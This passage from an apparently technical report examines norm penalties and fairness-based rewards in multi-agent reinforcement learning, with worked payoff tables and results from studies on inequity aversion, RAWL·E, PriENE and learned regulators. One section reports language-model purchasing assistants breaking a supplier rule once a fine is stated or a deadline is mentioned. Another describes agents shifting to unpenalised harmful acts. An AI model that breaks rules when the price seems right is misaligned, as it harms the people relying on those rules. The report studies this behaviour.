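Displacement can make a penalty look more effective than it is. The best policy without violations now earns 13 apples instead of 10, so the compliance threshold falls from 2 to (14 − 13)/2 = 0.5. A weak penalty ends the violations, and individual return drops by only one apple. An evaluation that reports only violations and individual return would suggest that almost nothing is lost when the agent complies, because the neighbour's loss appears only in group welfare.

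A second penalty could cover the beam, but it would need its own norm and its own detector. The agent may then switch to the act with the next-highest reward that neither norm covers, such as stripping a thin patch.

### Removing the penalty

Removing the penalty and continuing training can show whether the penalty alone kept the agent compliant. Training has to continue because a frozen policy does not change when the reward does. The agent also has to try the forbidden act occasionally, or it may remain compliant simply because its training never includes the act without the penalty.

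Li and colleagues trained separate networks with and without penalties, so their comparison does not answer this question. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) came closer to answering it in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*. Two learners repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. After seeing their choices, a planning program could raise or lower each learner's reward by up to 3 points. The researchers switched the planner off after 4,000 episodes and let the learners continue for another 4,000. The table gives the average probability that both cooperated.

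| Game | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The payoffs explain the differences. Mutual cooperation gave each learner 3 points. A learner that defected against a cooperator got 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 3.5 in chicken, so defecting became the more rewarding choice again once the incentives stopped. In the stag hunt it got only 2, so a selfish learner does better by cooperating as long as the other one cooperates.

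In the stag hunt, good behaviour outlasted the incentive even though each learner's objective still counted only its own payoff. The planner had moved the learners out of mutual defection, and neither could gain by going back. Removing the penalty is therefore an informative test only where an agent would then gain by violating the norm, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The learners were very simple, each with a single adjustable number, and the planner used rewards as well as punishments. It rewarded cooperation at first, then switched to punishing defection once defection had become rare. There seem to be no comparable published tests of a norm penalty alone.

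### Raising the gain

Another experiment keeps the penalty fixed and raises the gain from violating the norm. In the orchard, the tester could increase the gain per entry from 2 apples to 3, 5 and then 10. An agent that responds to gains and treats each entry as a loss of 4 points should stay out at 3 and enter at 5. An agent that still stays out at 10 may have learned to refuse at any gain, or to treat entry as a loss of more than 10 points. Raising the gain further can't distinguish these two possibilities as long as the agent stays out.

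A test of whether a penalty removes selfishness should increase only the gain from violating the norm. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) instead multiplies every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor. This tests how language models respond to higher stakes, but it doesn't change which choice is best.

Ling and colleagues came close to testing what happens when the gain from a violation increases. Their language models acted over 30 periods, with a memory of earlier periods, while the performance target kept rising. In a matched control run, the target stayed at its initial level. Some models complied at first and began to violate norms as the target rose, which is consistent with an agent that complies only while the gain from violating is small. But a higher target is only a rough proxy for a larger gain, and the study did not train the models with a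 known penalty.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, kept the gain from breaking a rule fixed and varied the fine. Twelve language models acted as purchasing assistants under a rule that required environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. With no fine mentioned, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added a fine of $2,400 but described an audit as unlikely, so breaking the rule was still cheaper on average.

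Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the prompt stated a fine, then returned to 100% when the prompt described a likely audit and a fine of $7,200. Once a fine was stated, the model behaved as expected under the price argument. That argument has more difficulty explaining its full compliance without a fine, because the prompt then attached no penalty to violating. Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect to a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

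Five models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, complied every time with or without the small fine, but another test suggests that they do respond to the gain from a violation. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models. The deadline made violating more attractive because uncertified suppliers delivered in two or three days and certified ones in seven or eight. That test also combined the small fine with weaker wording, which said only that a regulation covered such purchases, so the deadline may not explain the whole drop.

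The fines in this study were stated in a prompt, whereas a norm penalty changes the policy through training. Each setting had at most 25 trials, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, but the fall to 34% is far larger than that.

### Offering an unpenalised selfish act

A test for displacement gives the agent a selfish option that its training never penalised. In the orchard, a trainer could first teach an agent to stay out of the corner in a version without the beam, then add the beam, leave it unpenalised, and let the agent keep learning. If the agent has only learned to avoid the corner, it should start removing its neighbour with the beam, because doing so gains it 3 apples. An agent whose reward counted everyone's apples equally should leave the neighbour alone, because the group would lose 5 apples and gain only 3.

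The studies by Baumann and colleagues and by Okamoto and colleagues could not have detected displacement, because the learners in the first could only cooperate or defect and the purchasing assistants in the second could only choose a supplier.

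## Can the penalty fall on unfair outcomes instead of forbidden acts?

A penalty can depend on how rewards are distributed among the agents instead of on which acts they commit, so the designer needs no list of forbidden acts. In the earlier displacement example, an agent stopped entering the closed corner and removed its neighbour with the beam instead, because no norm covered the beam. A penalty on unequal outcomes applies to both acts.

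Suppose the orchard has only two agents, and each picks 10 apples if they leave each other alone. One of them loses β points for every apple it ends up with beyond the other's total. The table shows its options at β = 0.5.

| Policy | Own apples | Neighbour's apples | Total after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out and leaves the neighbour alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Enters the corner twice | 14 | 10 | 12 |
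| Removes the neighbour | 13 | 5 | 9 |

The agent no longer gains by removing its neighbour with the beam, although the designer never mentioned the beam. It still gains by entering the corner, because doing so takes nothing from the neighbour in that episode. Penalising unequal outcomes therefore does not replace a norm that protects something other than the agents' shares, such as the trees.

### Being behind and being ahead

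Research on such penalties in deep reinforcement learning largely starts from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They adapted a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of N agents, agent i receives

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

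where both sums run over all other agents j. The formula has three terms:

- rᵢ is the agent's own task reward;
- the α term adds up how far the agent is behind each agent that has more, divides by the number of other agents, and multiplies by α;
- the β term does the same for the agents that have less, with the weight β.

With α = β = 0, the agent is selfish. Suppose three agents have 12, 8 and 4 apples. The table uses α = 5 and β = 0.05, the weights that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results.

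| Apples | Penalty for being behind | Penalty for being ahead | Reward after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.025 × (4 + 8) = 0.3 | 11.7 |
| 8 | 2.5 × 4 = 10 | 0.025 × 4 = 0.1 | −2.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 × (4 + 8) = 30 | 0 | −26 |

At these weights, the agent with the fewest apples gains by harming the others. In the games that Hughes and colleagues used, an agent could fine another with a beam, which cost the target 50 points and the shooter 1. If the poorest agent fines the richest, the poorest agent's score falls to 3 and the richest's to −38, but the poorest agent's reward after penalties rises from −26 to about −10.5.

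Agents learned to act this way in a small two-player test. One player had half as many apples as the other and could press a button that destroyed whatever the other had not yet eaten. Agents penalised for being behind pressed it, although it brought them no apples. In another version, agents penalised for being ahead gave away apples from their own supply.

### Comparing rewards over time

Agents in an orchard rarely eat at the same moment, so comparing their rewards step by step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals that fade over time:

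eᵢ(t) = γδ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and δ sets how quickly old rewards fade. At each step, the running totals replace the rewards inside the two penalty terms, and every agent can observe everyone's total.

An apple stays in the total for many steps, so the agent is penalised for it repeatedly. If γδ = 0.95, one apple adds 1 to the total, then 0.95, then 0.90, and so on, for a sum of 20. Even with a β of only 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of everyone throughout loses 20 × 0.05 = 1 point for that apple, as much as it earned by eating it.

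### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest resembles the orchard. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents remove waste from a separate body of water, and cleaning earns no reward. Each agent does best by staying among the apples while others clean, but if none of them clean, no apples grow. Selfish learners failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game.

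In Cleanup, when all five agents had the penalty for being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's total return was high. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, since this creates apples for the others. The penalty for being behind brought no improvement, because penalising an agent for being behind does not make cleaning more attractive to it.

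In Harvest, the penalty for being ahead helped only slightly, while the penalty for being behind helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others for taking too much, so they learned to hold back. The fines used up much of what the group gained, and Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient.

The number of averse agents mattered because the two penalties affect the behaviour of different agents. A penalty for being ahead restrains only the agent that has it, so when only a few agents have it, the others can exploit them by eating while they clean. A penalty for being behind leads an agent to fine others, so even one such agent can make overeating less rewarding for the whole group.

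The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for being ahead in Cleanup or the penalty for being behind in Harvest. An agent that strips a patch is rewarded at once, but the damage comes much later and is as hard to learn from as a late penalty. A prompt penalty for inequality arrives earlier, so part of the improvement comes from making the long-term damage easier to learn about.

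### Diminishing rewards for strong agents

A designer can also restrain a strong agent without showing it anyone else's reward. In *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2018), each reward is worth less to an agent that has recently earned a lot:

r′ = r × F(I)

where I is the agent's own total reward over the last few steps. One choice of F is e^(−I/τ), where the designer sets τ. With τ = 2, an apple is worth 0.37 points to an agent that has just collected two others and 0.14 to one that has collected four. Another choice leaves the reward unchanged until I exceeds τ and then cuts it to zero. Each agent also observes its own I, so it can learn when to pause.

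Sun and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid with apples and in a game where agents chase prey. In the two-player games, the stronger agent moved two squares per turn and the weaker agent one. Diminishing rewards clearly increased the weaker agent's share. The cut-off version was easier to adjust than the exponential one. When apples were scarce, the method had little effect because the stronger agent rarely earned enough to trigger the reduction. Sun and colleagues intended this, since they wanted strong agents to hold back only when there was plenty.

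The stronger agent remains selfish in the sense used here, because its reward still counts only its own gains. It would slow down in the same way if it were alone in the orchard. The method can also lower the total harvest, because in these games a new apple or prey appears only after an agent has taken the previous one.

### RAWL·E and the worst-off agent

More recent work rewards an agent for improving the position of whoever has least. The philosopher John Rawls defended this principle, known as maximin. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built it into agents that they call RAWL·E. After each action, the agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after, and adds F to its task reward:

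- F = +0.4 if the minimum rose;
- F = 0 if it stayed the same;
- F = −0.4 if it fell.

Woodgate and colleagues call F a self-directed sanction because the agent imposes it on itself. In this report's terms, F is part of the reward, like a norm penalty.

The description of the experiments gives a different rule for the negative case: the agent loses 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but chose another action. Every agent's health declines at each step, so under the first rule an agent could lose points even when nothing it could do would help.

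Four agents gather berries on a grid and die if their health runs out. They can eat berries or throw them to one another. In the "capabilities" game, tall agents can reach only berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the "allotment" game, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. An agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it can survive on its health and the berries it carries.

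The baseline agents were DQNs without the sanction. They still earned 0.5 points for throwing a berry to another agent, so they were not purely selfish. The table gives averages over 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps. The inequality figures are Gini indices, which are 0 if all agents have the same amount and approach 1 if one agent has everything.

| Measure | Allotment, baseline | Allotment, RAWL·E | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL·E |
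|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |

The sanction halved inequality in the allotment game and raised the lowest well-being by about half. The differences in berries eaten, both for the worst-off agent and in total, were not statistically significant.

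Woodgate and colleagues do not report individual return separately. The nearest measure is berries eaten per agent, which averaged 4.7 for the baseline and 5.2 for RAWL·E in the allotment game. There is therefore no sign that agents ate less on average when the distribution was fairer.

However, the RAWL·E agents differ from the baseline agents in more than the sanction. To keep RAWL·E agents from receiving more reward overall, Woodgate and colleagues lowered the agents' reward for finding or eating a berry from 1.0 to 0.8, but left the reward for throwing one at 0.5. This made throwing more attractive relative to eating, even without the sanction. A baseline with the same lower rewards would show how much of the improvement came from the sanction.

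### PriENE and several principles at once

In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (2025), Woodgate and Ajmeri extend the method to four ethical principles, in agents called PriENE. Egoism enters through the agent's own task reward. The other three compare everyone's well-being before and after an action:

- utilitarianism checks whether the total rose;
- maximin checks whether the minimum rose;
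- egalitarianism checks whether the summed distances from the average, Σ|uᵢ − mean|, fell.

Each principle returns a positive, neutral or negative sanction f, and the agent learns from the task reward plus their average:

r′ = r + (f₁ + … + f_m)/m

Suppose three agents have well-being of 10, 6 and 2, and each sanction is +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether its measure improves, stays the same or worsens. If the best-off agent gains 2, the total rises, the minimum stays the same and the distances from the average grow, so the sanctions are +1, 0 and −1 and cancel out. If the best-off agent instead gives 1 to the worst-off, the total stays the same and the other two measures improve, so the sanctions are 0, +1 and +1, which average about 0.67.

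Woodgate and Ajmeri compared PriENE with groups that followed only one principle. Each agent could collect berries of only one colour, and some colours were more plentiful. The results are averages over 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps.

| Measure | Egoism | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Poorest agent's berries | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
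| Richest agent's berries | 35.48 | 42.90 | 37.95 | 29.28 | 35.00 |
| Total berries | 69.12 | 77.14 | 79.51 | 65.82 | 78.64 |
| Steps survived | 95.08 | 100.55 | 106.20 | 94.83 | 106.85 |

PriENE came first or second on every measure except the richest agent's berries. Compared with egoism, it raised the total number of berries by 14% and left the richest agent with almost as many. Most of the increase came from longer survival, since both groups collected about 0.73 berries per step. PriENE's distribution was the fairest in the table but still very unequal, with its richest agent having twelve times as many berries as its poorest.

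Woodgate and Ajmeri describe the results as preliminary and report no significance tests, so the 0.01 gap in inequality between PriENE and the egalitarian group may be due to chance. Averaging also gives every principle the same weight, which is itself a choice about how to balance them.

### Choosing the weights

The designer must still choose the size of the penalty when it falls on outcomes instead of acts. In the earlier example of the thin patch, the picker gains 0.75 apples overall and each of the other eleven agents loses 0.25. If the picker is already level with or ahead of everyone, its lead over each agent grows by one apple, so it loses β, and picking still increases its net reward if β is below 0.75.

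The penalty for being behind has the opposite effect. If the picker is at least one apple behind every other agent, the same act narrows each gap by one apple, and the picker's reward rises by 0.75 + α. At α = 5, an agent that has fallen behind has a much stronger incentive to strip the patch than a selfish agent.

The penalty for being ahead also grows with the gain, unlike a fixed penalty per violation. If an agent that is level or ahead gains g and each of the others loses h, its penalty rises by β(g + h). With β above 1, no gain makes the act worthwhile, so the price argument does not apply in its usual form. But such an agent would also refuse a harmless extra apple, or throw away one it already had. The sanction in RAWL·E has a fixed size, so a reward can outweigh it. Eating a berry earns 0.8 points, twice what the agent loses for failing to help the worst-off.

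*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) retested the inequity-averse agent with a newer learning method and found that it was sensitive to the weights on its inequity penalties. In Clean Up, a strong penalty for being ahead made agents stop eating. An agent that had just eaten looked far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples were about to grow for the cleaner. The tuning procedure therefore settled on a weak penalty.

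In a version of Harvest with seven agents, the inequity-averse group finished with an average total of −1,935 points, even after tuning. The agents fired at one another, losing 50 points each time they were hit, or almost stopped harvesting. The map and group size differed from those in the 2018 study, so this is not an exact replication.

Looking ahead can correct the mistake about cleaners. Mohamed and colleagues added an estimate of each agent's future reward to its running total. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) also uses future rewards, but combines them in a different formula, which for two agents is

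u = (a × r_self^ρ + (1 − a) × r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a sets how much the agent's own reward counts and ρ sets how much equality counts. With a = 0.5, rewards of 12 and 4 combine to 8 at ρ = 1, which is the plain average, and to 6 at ρ = −1. As ρ falls further, the result approaches 4, the lower of the two rewards. Wei and colleagues report higher total reward and more equality than with inequity aversion in both Cleanup and Harvest, but the designer still has to choose a and ρ.

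### Rewards that agents cannot see

All these methods except diminishing rewards need information about how the other agents are doing. Inequity-averse agents observe everyone's running total, and RAWL·E agents observe everyone's well-being. A simulation can supply these figures, but separately built machines have no incentive to share them.

Mohamed and colleagues let each agent estimate the others' rewards instead. An agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the same predictor to the others' observations and actions. In Clean Up with five agents, inequity-averse agents with these estimates and the look-ahead each earned about 270 points and did about a fifth of the cleaning. In the most productive group, agents saw the true rewards and valued the others' average reward. They collected 1,530 apples in total, about 180 more than the inequity-averse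 group, but the poorest agent got nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

The estimates still require access to the other agents' observations and actions during training. When each agent's view shrank to a 15-by-15 window, the inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead stopped cooperating. Their reward estimates remained accurate, but the look-ahead was based on only the small part of the map around each agent, so it showed gaps that did not exist.

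### Rewards that are not comparable

Even visible rewards may not be comparable. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and receives five extra years whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a loyal partner, the betrayer serves five years and the partner serves three. Because the loyal partner has the shorter sentence, inequity aversion penalises the partner for being better off.

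A similar problem arose in Harvest when five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and another five earned 1.5. The low-reward agents were so heavily penalised for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues therefore rescaled each agent's running total to its own range:

ê = (e − e_min)/(e_max − e_min)

where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest totals that the agent has had so far. With this change and a version of the method that uses only local information, both groups harvested and fired at each other less.

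Rescaling has its own weakness, because the range reflects what an agent has achieved rather than what it could have. If the other agents have never left it more than two apples, it counts as doing as well as possible when it has two.

In a test without rescaling, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up and 1 point to the others. All agents ate about the same number of apples, so those two ended with about twice the return of the others, whether the group used true or estimated rewards.

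## What changes when several penalised agents learn together?

When several agents learn at once, the gain from breaking a norm depends on how the others behave. A trespasser in the closed corner of the orchard, for example, gains more if everyone else stays out and the trees are full. The compliance threshold can move during training, so a penalty that was large enough at the start may later be too small.

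### A prisoner's dilemma with a fine

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A norm forbids defecting, and the trainer subtracts a fine f from the reward of any player who defects. Each player moves only once, so f is the penalty weight λ. The table shows one player's reward after the fine.

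| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 − f | 1 − f |

Without a fine, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector. The effect of the fine therefore depends on its size:

- below f = 1, defecting is better whatever the other player does;
- above f = 2, cooperating is better whatever the other player does;
- between 1 and 2, a player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

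With a fine between 1 and 2, the game has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a further equilibrium, both players follow the same policy and randomise. If the other player cooperates with probability q, defecting gains on average

q(2 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − f) = q + 1 − f

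A player has reason to randomise only if this gain is zero, so q = f − 1.

| Fine | Chance that each player cooperates | Individual return | Reward after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.25 | 25% | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 1.75 | 75% | 2.69 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

As the penalty weight rises, compliance in this equilibrium rises smoothly, whereas a single agent's best policy changed in jumps. Each player's return also triples, although a single agent's return could never rise with the penalty weight. Returns rise because each player loses at most 2 points by cooperating and gains at least 3 when the other cooperates.

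The players are still selfish. With a fine of f = 1.5, each cooperates half the time only because both options give the same average reward. Fines below 1 don't change behaviour. At f = 0.9, both players still defect, and each keeps 0.1 points after the fine.

### When players do best by copying each other

A moderate fine has a different effect if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. Suppose two defectors get 2 points each instead of 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 instead of 5. Defecting then gains 1 point against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. With a fine of f = 1.5, each player does best by copying the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

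With a fine between 1 and 2, two training runs can end with opposite results, depending on how the players start. Those who start by defecting have no reason to stop unless the fine exceeds 2, while those already cooperating have a reason to defect only if it falls below 1. A designer could use a heavy fine to bring about cooperation and a lighter one to maintain it. In the stag hunt that Baumann and colleagues tested, players kept cooperating without any incentive once the planner had established cooperation.

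### Penalising only some of the agents

Suppose the trainer fines only one of the two players in the original game, by more than 2 points. That player cooperates and receives 0, while the other defects and receives 5. Without any fine, each would have received 1. Any fine above 1 point has the same result, because the unfined player defects whatever the other does.

The penalty halves the number of violations and raises the players' total return from 2 to 5 points, but the player who complies is worse off than before and the one who violates the norm takes everything. Averages alone make the result look like a success because they hide the difference between the players' returns.

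This can happen when different developers build the agents that share an environment. Cheang, Brandão and Sichman, in *Centralized norm enforcement in mixed-motive multiagent reinforcement learning*, give the example of self-driving cars whose makers compete for customers. A car that overtakes recklessly arrives sooner, so they doubt its maker has the right incentive to make it considerate. For the same reason, a maker may not want to penalise its own cars if its rivals do not penalise theirs.

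### Why agents may miss the equilibrium

Agents that learn at the same time may not reach the equilibrium a designer has calculated. At f = 1.5, that equilibrium has each player cooperating with probability 0.5. If player A happens to cooperate 60% of the time, player B earns an average of 0.1 points more by defecting than by cooperating, so B defects more often. Cooperating then becomes the better choice for A, so A cooperates more and B defects even more. If both adjust their policies in small steps, A ends up always cooperating and B always defecting. Their individual returns are 0 and 5, the same as if the trainer had fined only A.

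Players that always switch to the option that currently earns more can also fail by switching back and forth together for as long as training lasts. When both cooperate, each would earn more by defecting, so both defect, and then each would earn more by cooperating, so both switch back. Each player violates the norm half the time on average, as in the calculated equilibrium, but always in the same rounds as the other player.

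Players that share a network use the same policy, so they cannot diverge. If the network changes in small steps, its policy moves back towards 0.5 after any deviation. But agents from different developers cannot be expected to share a network.

Each agent's experience goes out of date as the other agents learn. An agent that trained mostly against defectors has learned that violating the norm gains 1 point, but violating it against cooperators gains 2. A designer who measures the gain early in training can also underestimate it and set the fine too low.

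A fine above 2 avoids these problems in theory, because cooperating is then better at every stage of training. Game theorists call such a policy dominant because it is best for an agent whatever the others do. The agent can learn it without having to predict their behaviour.

### Norms in a game with two learners

In *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) looked for penalties that rule out every equilibrium with violations. They extended sequential social dilemmas with norms and with rewards for praiseworthy acts. They call a game a sequential moral dilemma if agents could all behave ethically but at least one equilibrium is unethical.

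The example is the garbage game described earlier, but with two learning agents. Each agent can either push the garbage out of its way at once, even if the garbage hits the other agent, or take it to a wastebasket. The table shows an agent's discounted return before any penalties or extra rewards.

| | The other uses the wastebasket | The other pushes the garbage away |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the wastebasket | 5.30 | 4.37 |
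| Pushes the garbage away | 6.38 | 5.45 |

An agent gains 1.08 by pushing the garbage away, whatever the other agent does. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that behave well earn slightly less than two that do not, so this is not a social dilemma by the definition used here. The norm still protects agents from being hit and keeps the street clean.

To find large enough penalties, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a simple test for each agent:

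(lowest return from the best ethical response to the others) > (highest return from any unethical policy)

Both returns include the penalties and the ethical rewards. If the condition holds for every agent, an unethical policy is never a best response, so every equilibrium is ethical. The test requires an ethical policy to exist.

The condition is stricter than necessary because it compares results against different opponents. In the fined prisoner's dilemma, it compares a cooperator who meets a defector with a defector who meets a cooperator. This gives 0 > 5 − f, so the fine would have to exceed 5, although 2 is enough. In the garbage game, the penalty and reward must make up a difference of 6.38 − 4.37 = 2.01, almost twice the actual gain of 1.08. The researchers set both the penalty and the reward for using the wastebasket to 10 by hand. They note that other values would also work and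 that checking the condition can take a lot of computation in larger games.

They trained both agents with Q-learning and repeated the experiment 300 times for each set of rewards.

| Reward in training | Average steps to the goal | Episodes in which an agent was hurt | Garbage in a wastebasket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
| With the norm penalty | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
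| With the penalty and the wastebasket reward | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

The penalty ended the violence and made trips about 10% longer. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this case "regimented", although the agents were still able to throw garbage at each other. The agents used the wastebasket every time only when they also received the additional reward, which had almost no further effect on travel time.

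The theorem guarantees that every equilibrium is ethical, but not that the agents will reach one. They did in this game, which is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to larger games. This game has only two agents and one piece of garbage, and an agent's gain from a violation hardly depends on what the other agent does.

### Computing one weight for many agents

The same research group later extended ethical embedding from one agent to several, so that the designer no longer has to choose the weight by hand. Their method treats a problem with n agents as n single-agent problems. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent can treat them as part of its environment, and the single-agent method can find a sufficient weight. The method aims for a weight that makes ethical behaviour dominant, as a fine above 2 does in the prisoner's dilemma.

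Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, point out that this guarantee rests on strict assumptions. Agents must observe the full state, and their learning method must reach the optimum. The researchers therefore developed an approximate version for larger games with partial observations:

1. They train the agents with a method that ranks the ethical reward above the task reward. This produces a reference policy for the group.
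2. They search for the lowest weight at which agents trained on a single combined reward should prefer the reference policy. A binary search repeatedly halves the range of possible weights.
3. They build the final environment with that weight, so that any developer can train agents in it with an ordinary learning method.

They want the lowest sufficient weight because, in their experiments, a large one could keep agents from learning their own tasks, and because reward may cost something to provide once agents are in use. They tested the method in a version of an apple-gathering game with more than 10⁶⁴ states, where agents must help one another for the whole group to survive. They report that agents learned to help one another in the environments the method produced.

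The approximate version has no formal guarantee, because its ranking method uses neural networks, which may not find an equilibrium, and because the researchers assume rather than prove that a sufficient weight exists. Their definition of an ethical environment also requires only that at least one equilibrium be ethical. The game in which players copy each other meets this requirement at f = 1.5, even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation yields 3 points and mutual defection only 0.5 after the fine, but a player that expects the other to defect still does better by defecting.

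### A regulator that learns the norm

In all these methods, the designer decides in advance what the norm forbids. Cheang, Brandão and Sichman instead trained a separate agent, the regulator, to choose both the norm and the fine.

Five players share a renewable resource. On its turn, a player takes between 0 and 1,500 units and earns a reward equal to what it takes. After each round of five turns, the remaining stock R grows by

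0.3 × R × (1 − R/50,000)

Growth peaks at 3,750 units per round, or 750 per player, when R = 25,000. An episode lasts 1,000 turns unless the stock runs out first.

The regulator sets a consumption limit l and a multiplier k for the fine. A player that takes c units when only l are allowed pays

(c − l) × (1 + k)

and keeps c − (c − l)(1 + k) = l − k(c − l). The fine takes away everything above the limit plus k times that amount. Suppose the limit is 750 and a player takes 1,500. With k = 0.5, it keeps 375 units, and with k = 3, it loses 1,500. A player that respects the limit keeps 750.

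A player who exceeds the limit therefore loses reward immediately for any k above zero. Because the fine grows with the violation, this design removes the need to find a compliance threshold. But it assumes that the regulator observes exactly how much every player takes.

The fine counts as a sanction in this report because the regulator acts inside the environment. The players observe the current limit and multiplier along with the stock, so they can respond to a new limit without further training, at least if it resembles limits they have seen before.

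Before each decision, the regulator observes the remaining stock and how recent growth compares with recent consumption. Its reward is proportional to the players' total consumption over the following period. It is the only agent rewarded for the whole group's consumption. The players remain selfish and use standard learning methods.

Without the regulator, the players emptied the stock near the start of each episode. With the regulator, they also took as much as possible at first. After about 500 episodes, the regulator learned that a lower limit increased total consumption and gradually moved the limit towards 750. By the end of training, total consumption was fairly close to the benchmark of 750,000 units, which corresponds to 200 rounds at the highest growth rate.

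The regulator's reward does not include fairness, which matters little here because all players share one policy and face the same limit. If the players were unequal, a regulator rewarded for total consumption could let one of them take nearly everything. Cheang and colleagues also warn that a poorly designed regulator could lead the group to a bad outcome.

### Harsher fines and more frequent updates

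*Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, a follow-up by Cheang, José and Sichman, varied the multiplier and how often the regulator acted. It used the same game and ran each setting ten times.

To test the effect of harsher penalties, they fixed the multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and let the regulator choose only the limit. Total consumption tended to settle at a higher level with multipliers of 2 and 3 than with 0.5 and 1. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier as well brought no noticeable benefit.

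If the fine follows the formula from the earlier study, even a multiplier of 0.5 makes compliance more rewarding than violation, so the harsher fines must have helped in some other way. Cheang and colleagues suggest that harsher fines gave the players a stronger signal to learn from. In NormGym, by contrast, a penalty well above the threshold left agents standing still. This may be because a player in the present game can avoid the fine simply by taking less, while the NormGym newcomer had to find an unfamiliar route. Cheang and colleagues do not know whether still higher multipliers would help.

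The researchers varied how often the regulator acted, setting it to every 50, 100, 200 or 500 turns. The regulator that acted every 50 turns reached the highest total, about 600,000 units. Its average then fell by about a third around the 4,000th episode, which the researchers tentatively attribute to unstable training. When the regulator acted every 200 turns, consumption did not stabilise at the level of the more frequent settings, and when it acted every 500 turns, consumption never reached that level.

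How often the regulator acts matters even when the limit is only slightly too high. Suppose the stock is 25,000 and the regulator sets the limit at 900 instead of 750. If every player takes the full amount, the stock runs out after about 70 turns. A regulator that acts every 50 turns can still lower the limit in time, but one that acts every 100 turns cannot. With no effective limit, the players can empty the same stock in about 25 turns, so even the fastest regulator must have an effective limit in place beforehand.

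The experiment does not separate the effect of acting more often from the effect of having more training. In an episode of 1,000 turns, a regulator makes 20 decisions if it acts every 50 turns but two if it acts every 500. The slower regulators therefore had much less experience to learn from, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. The players under slower regulators also spent more time with an empty stock, where nothing they did affected their reward. Giving every regulator the same number of decisions during training would show how much the frequency itself matters.

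### Monitoring and intervention at run time

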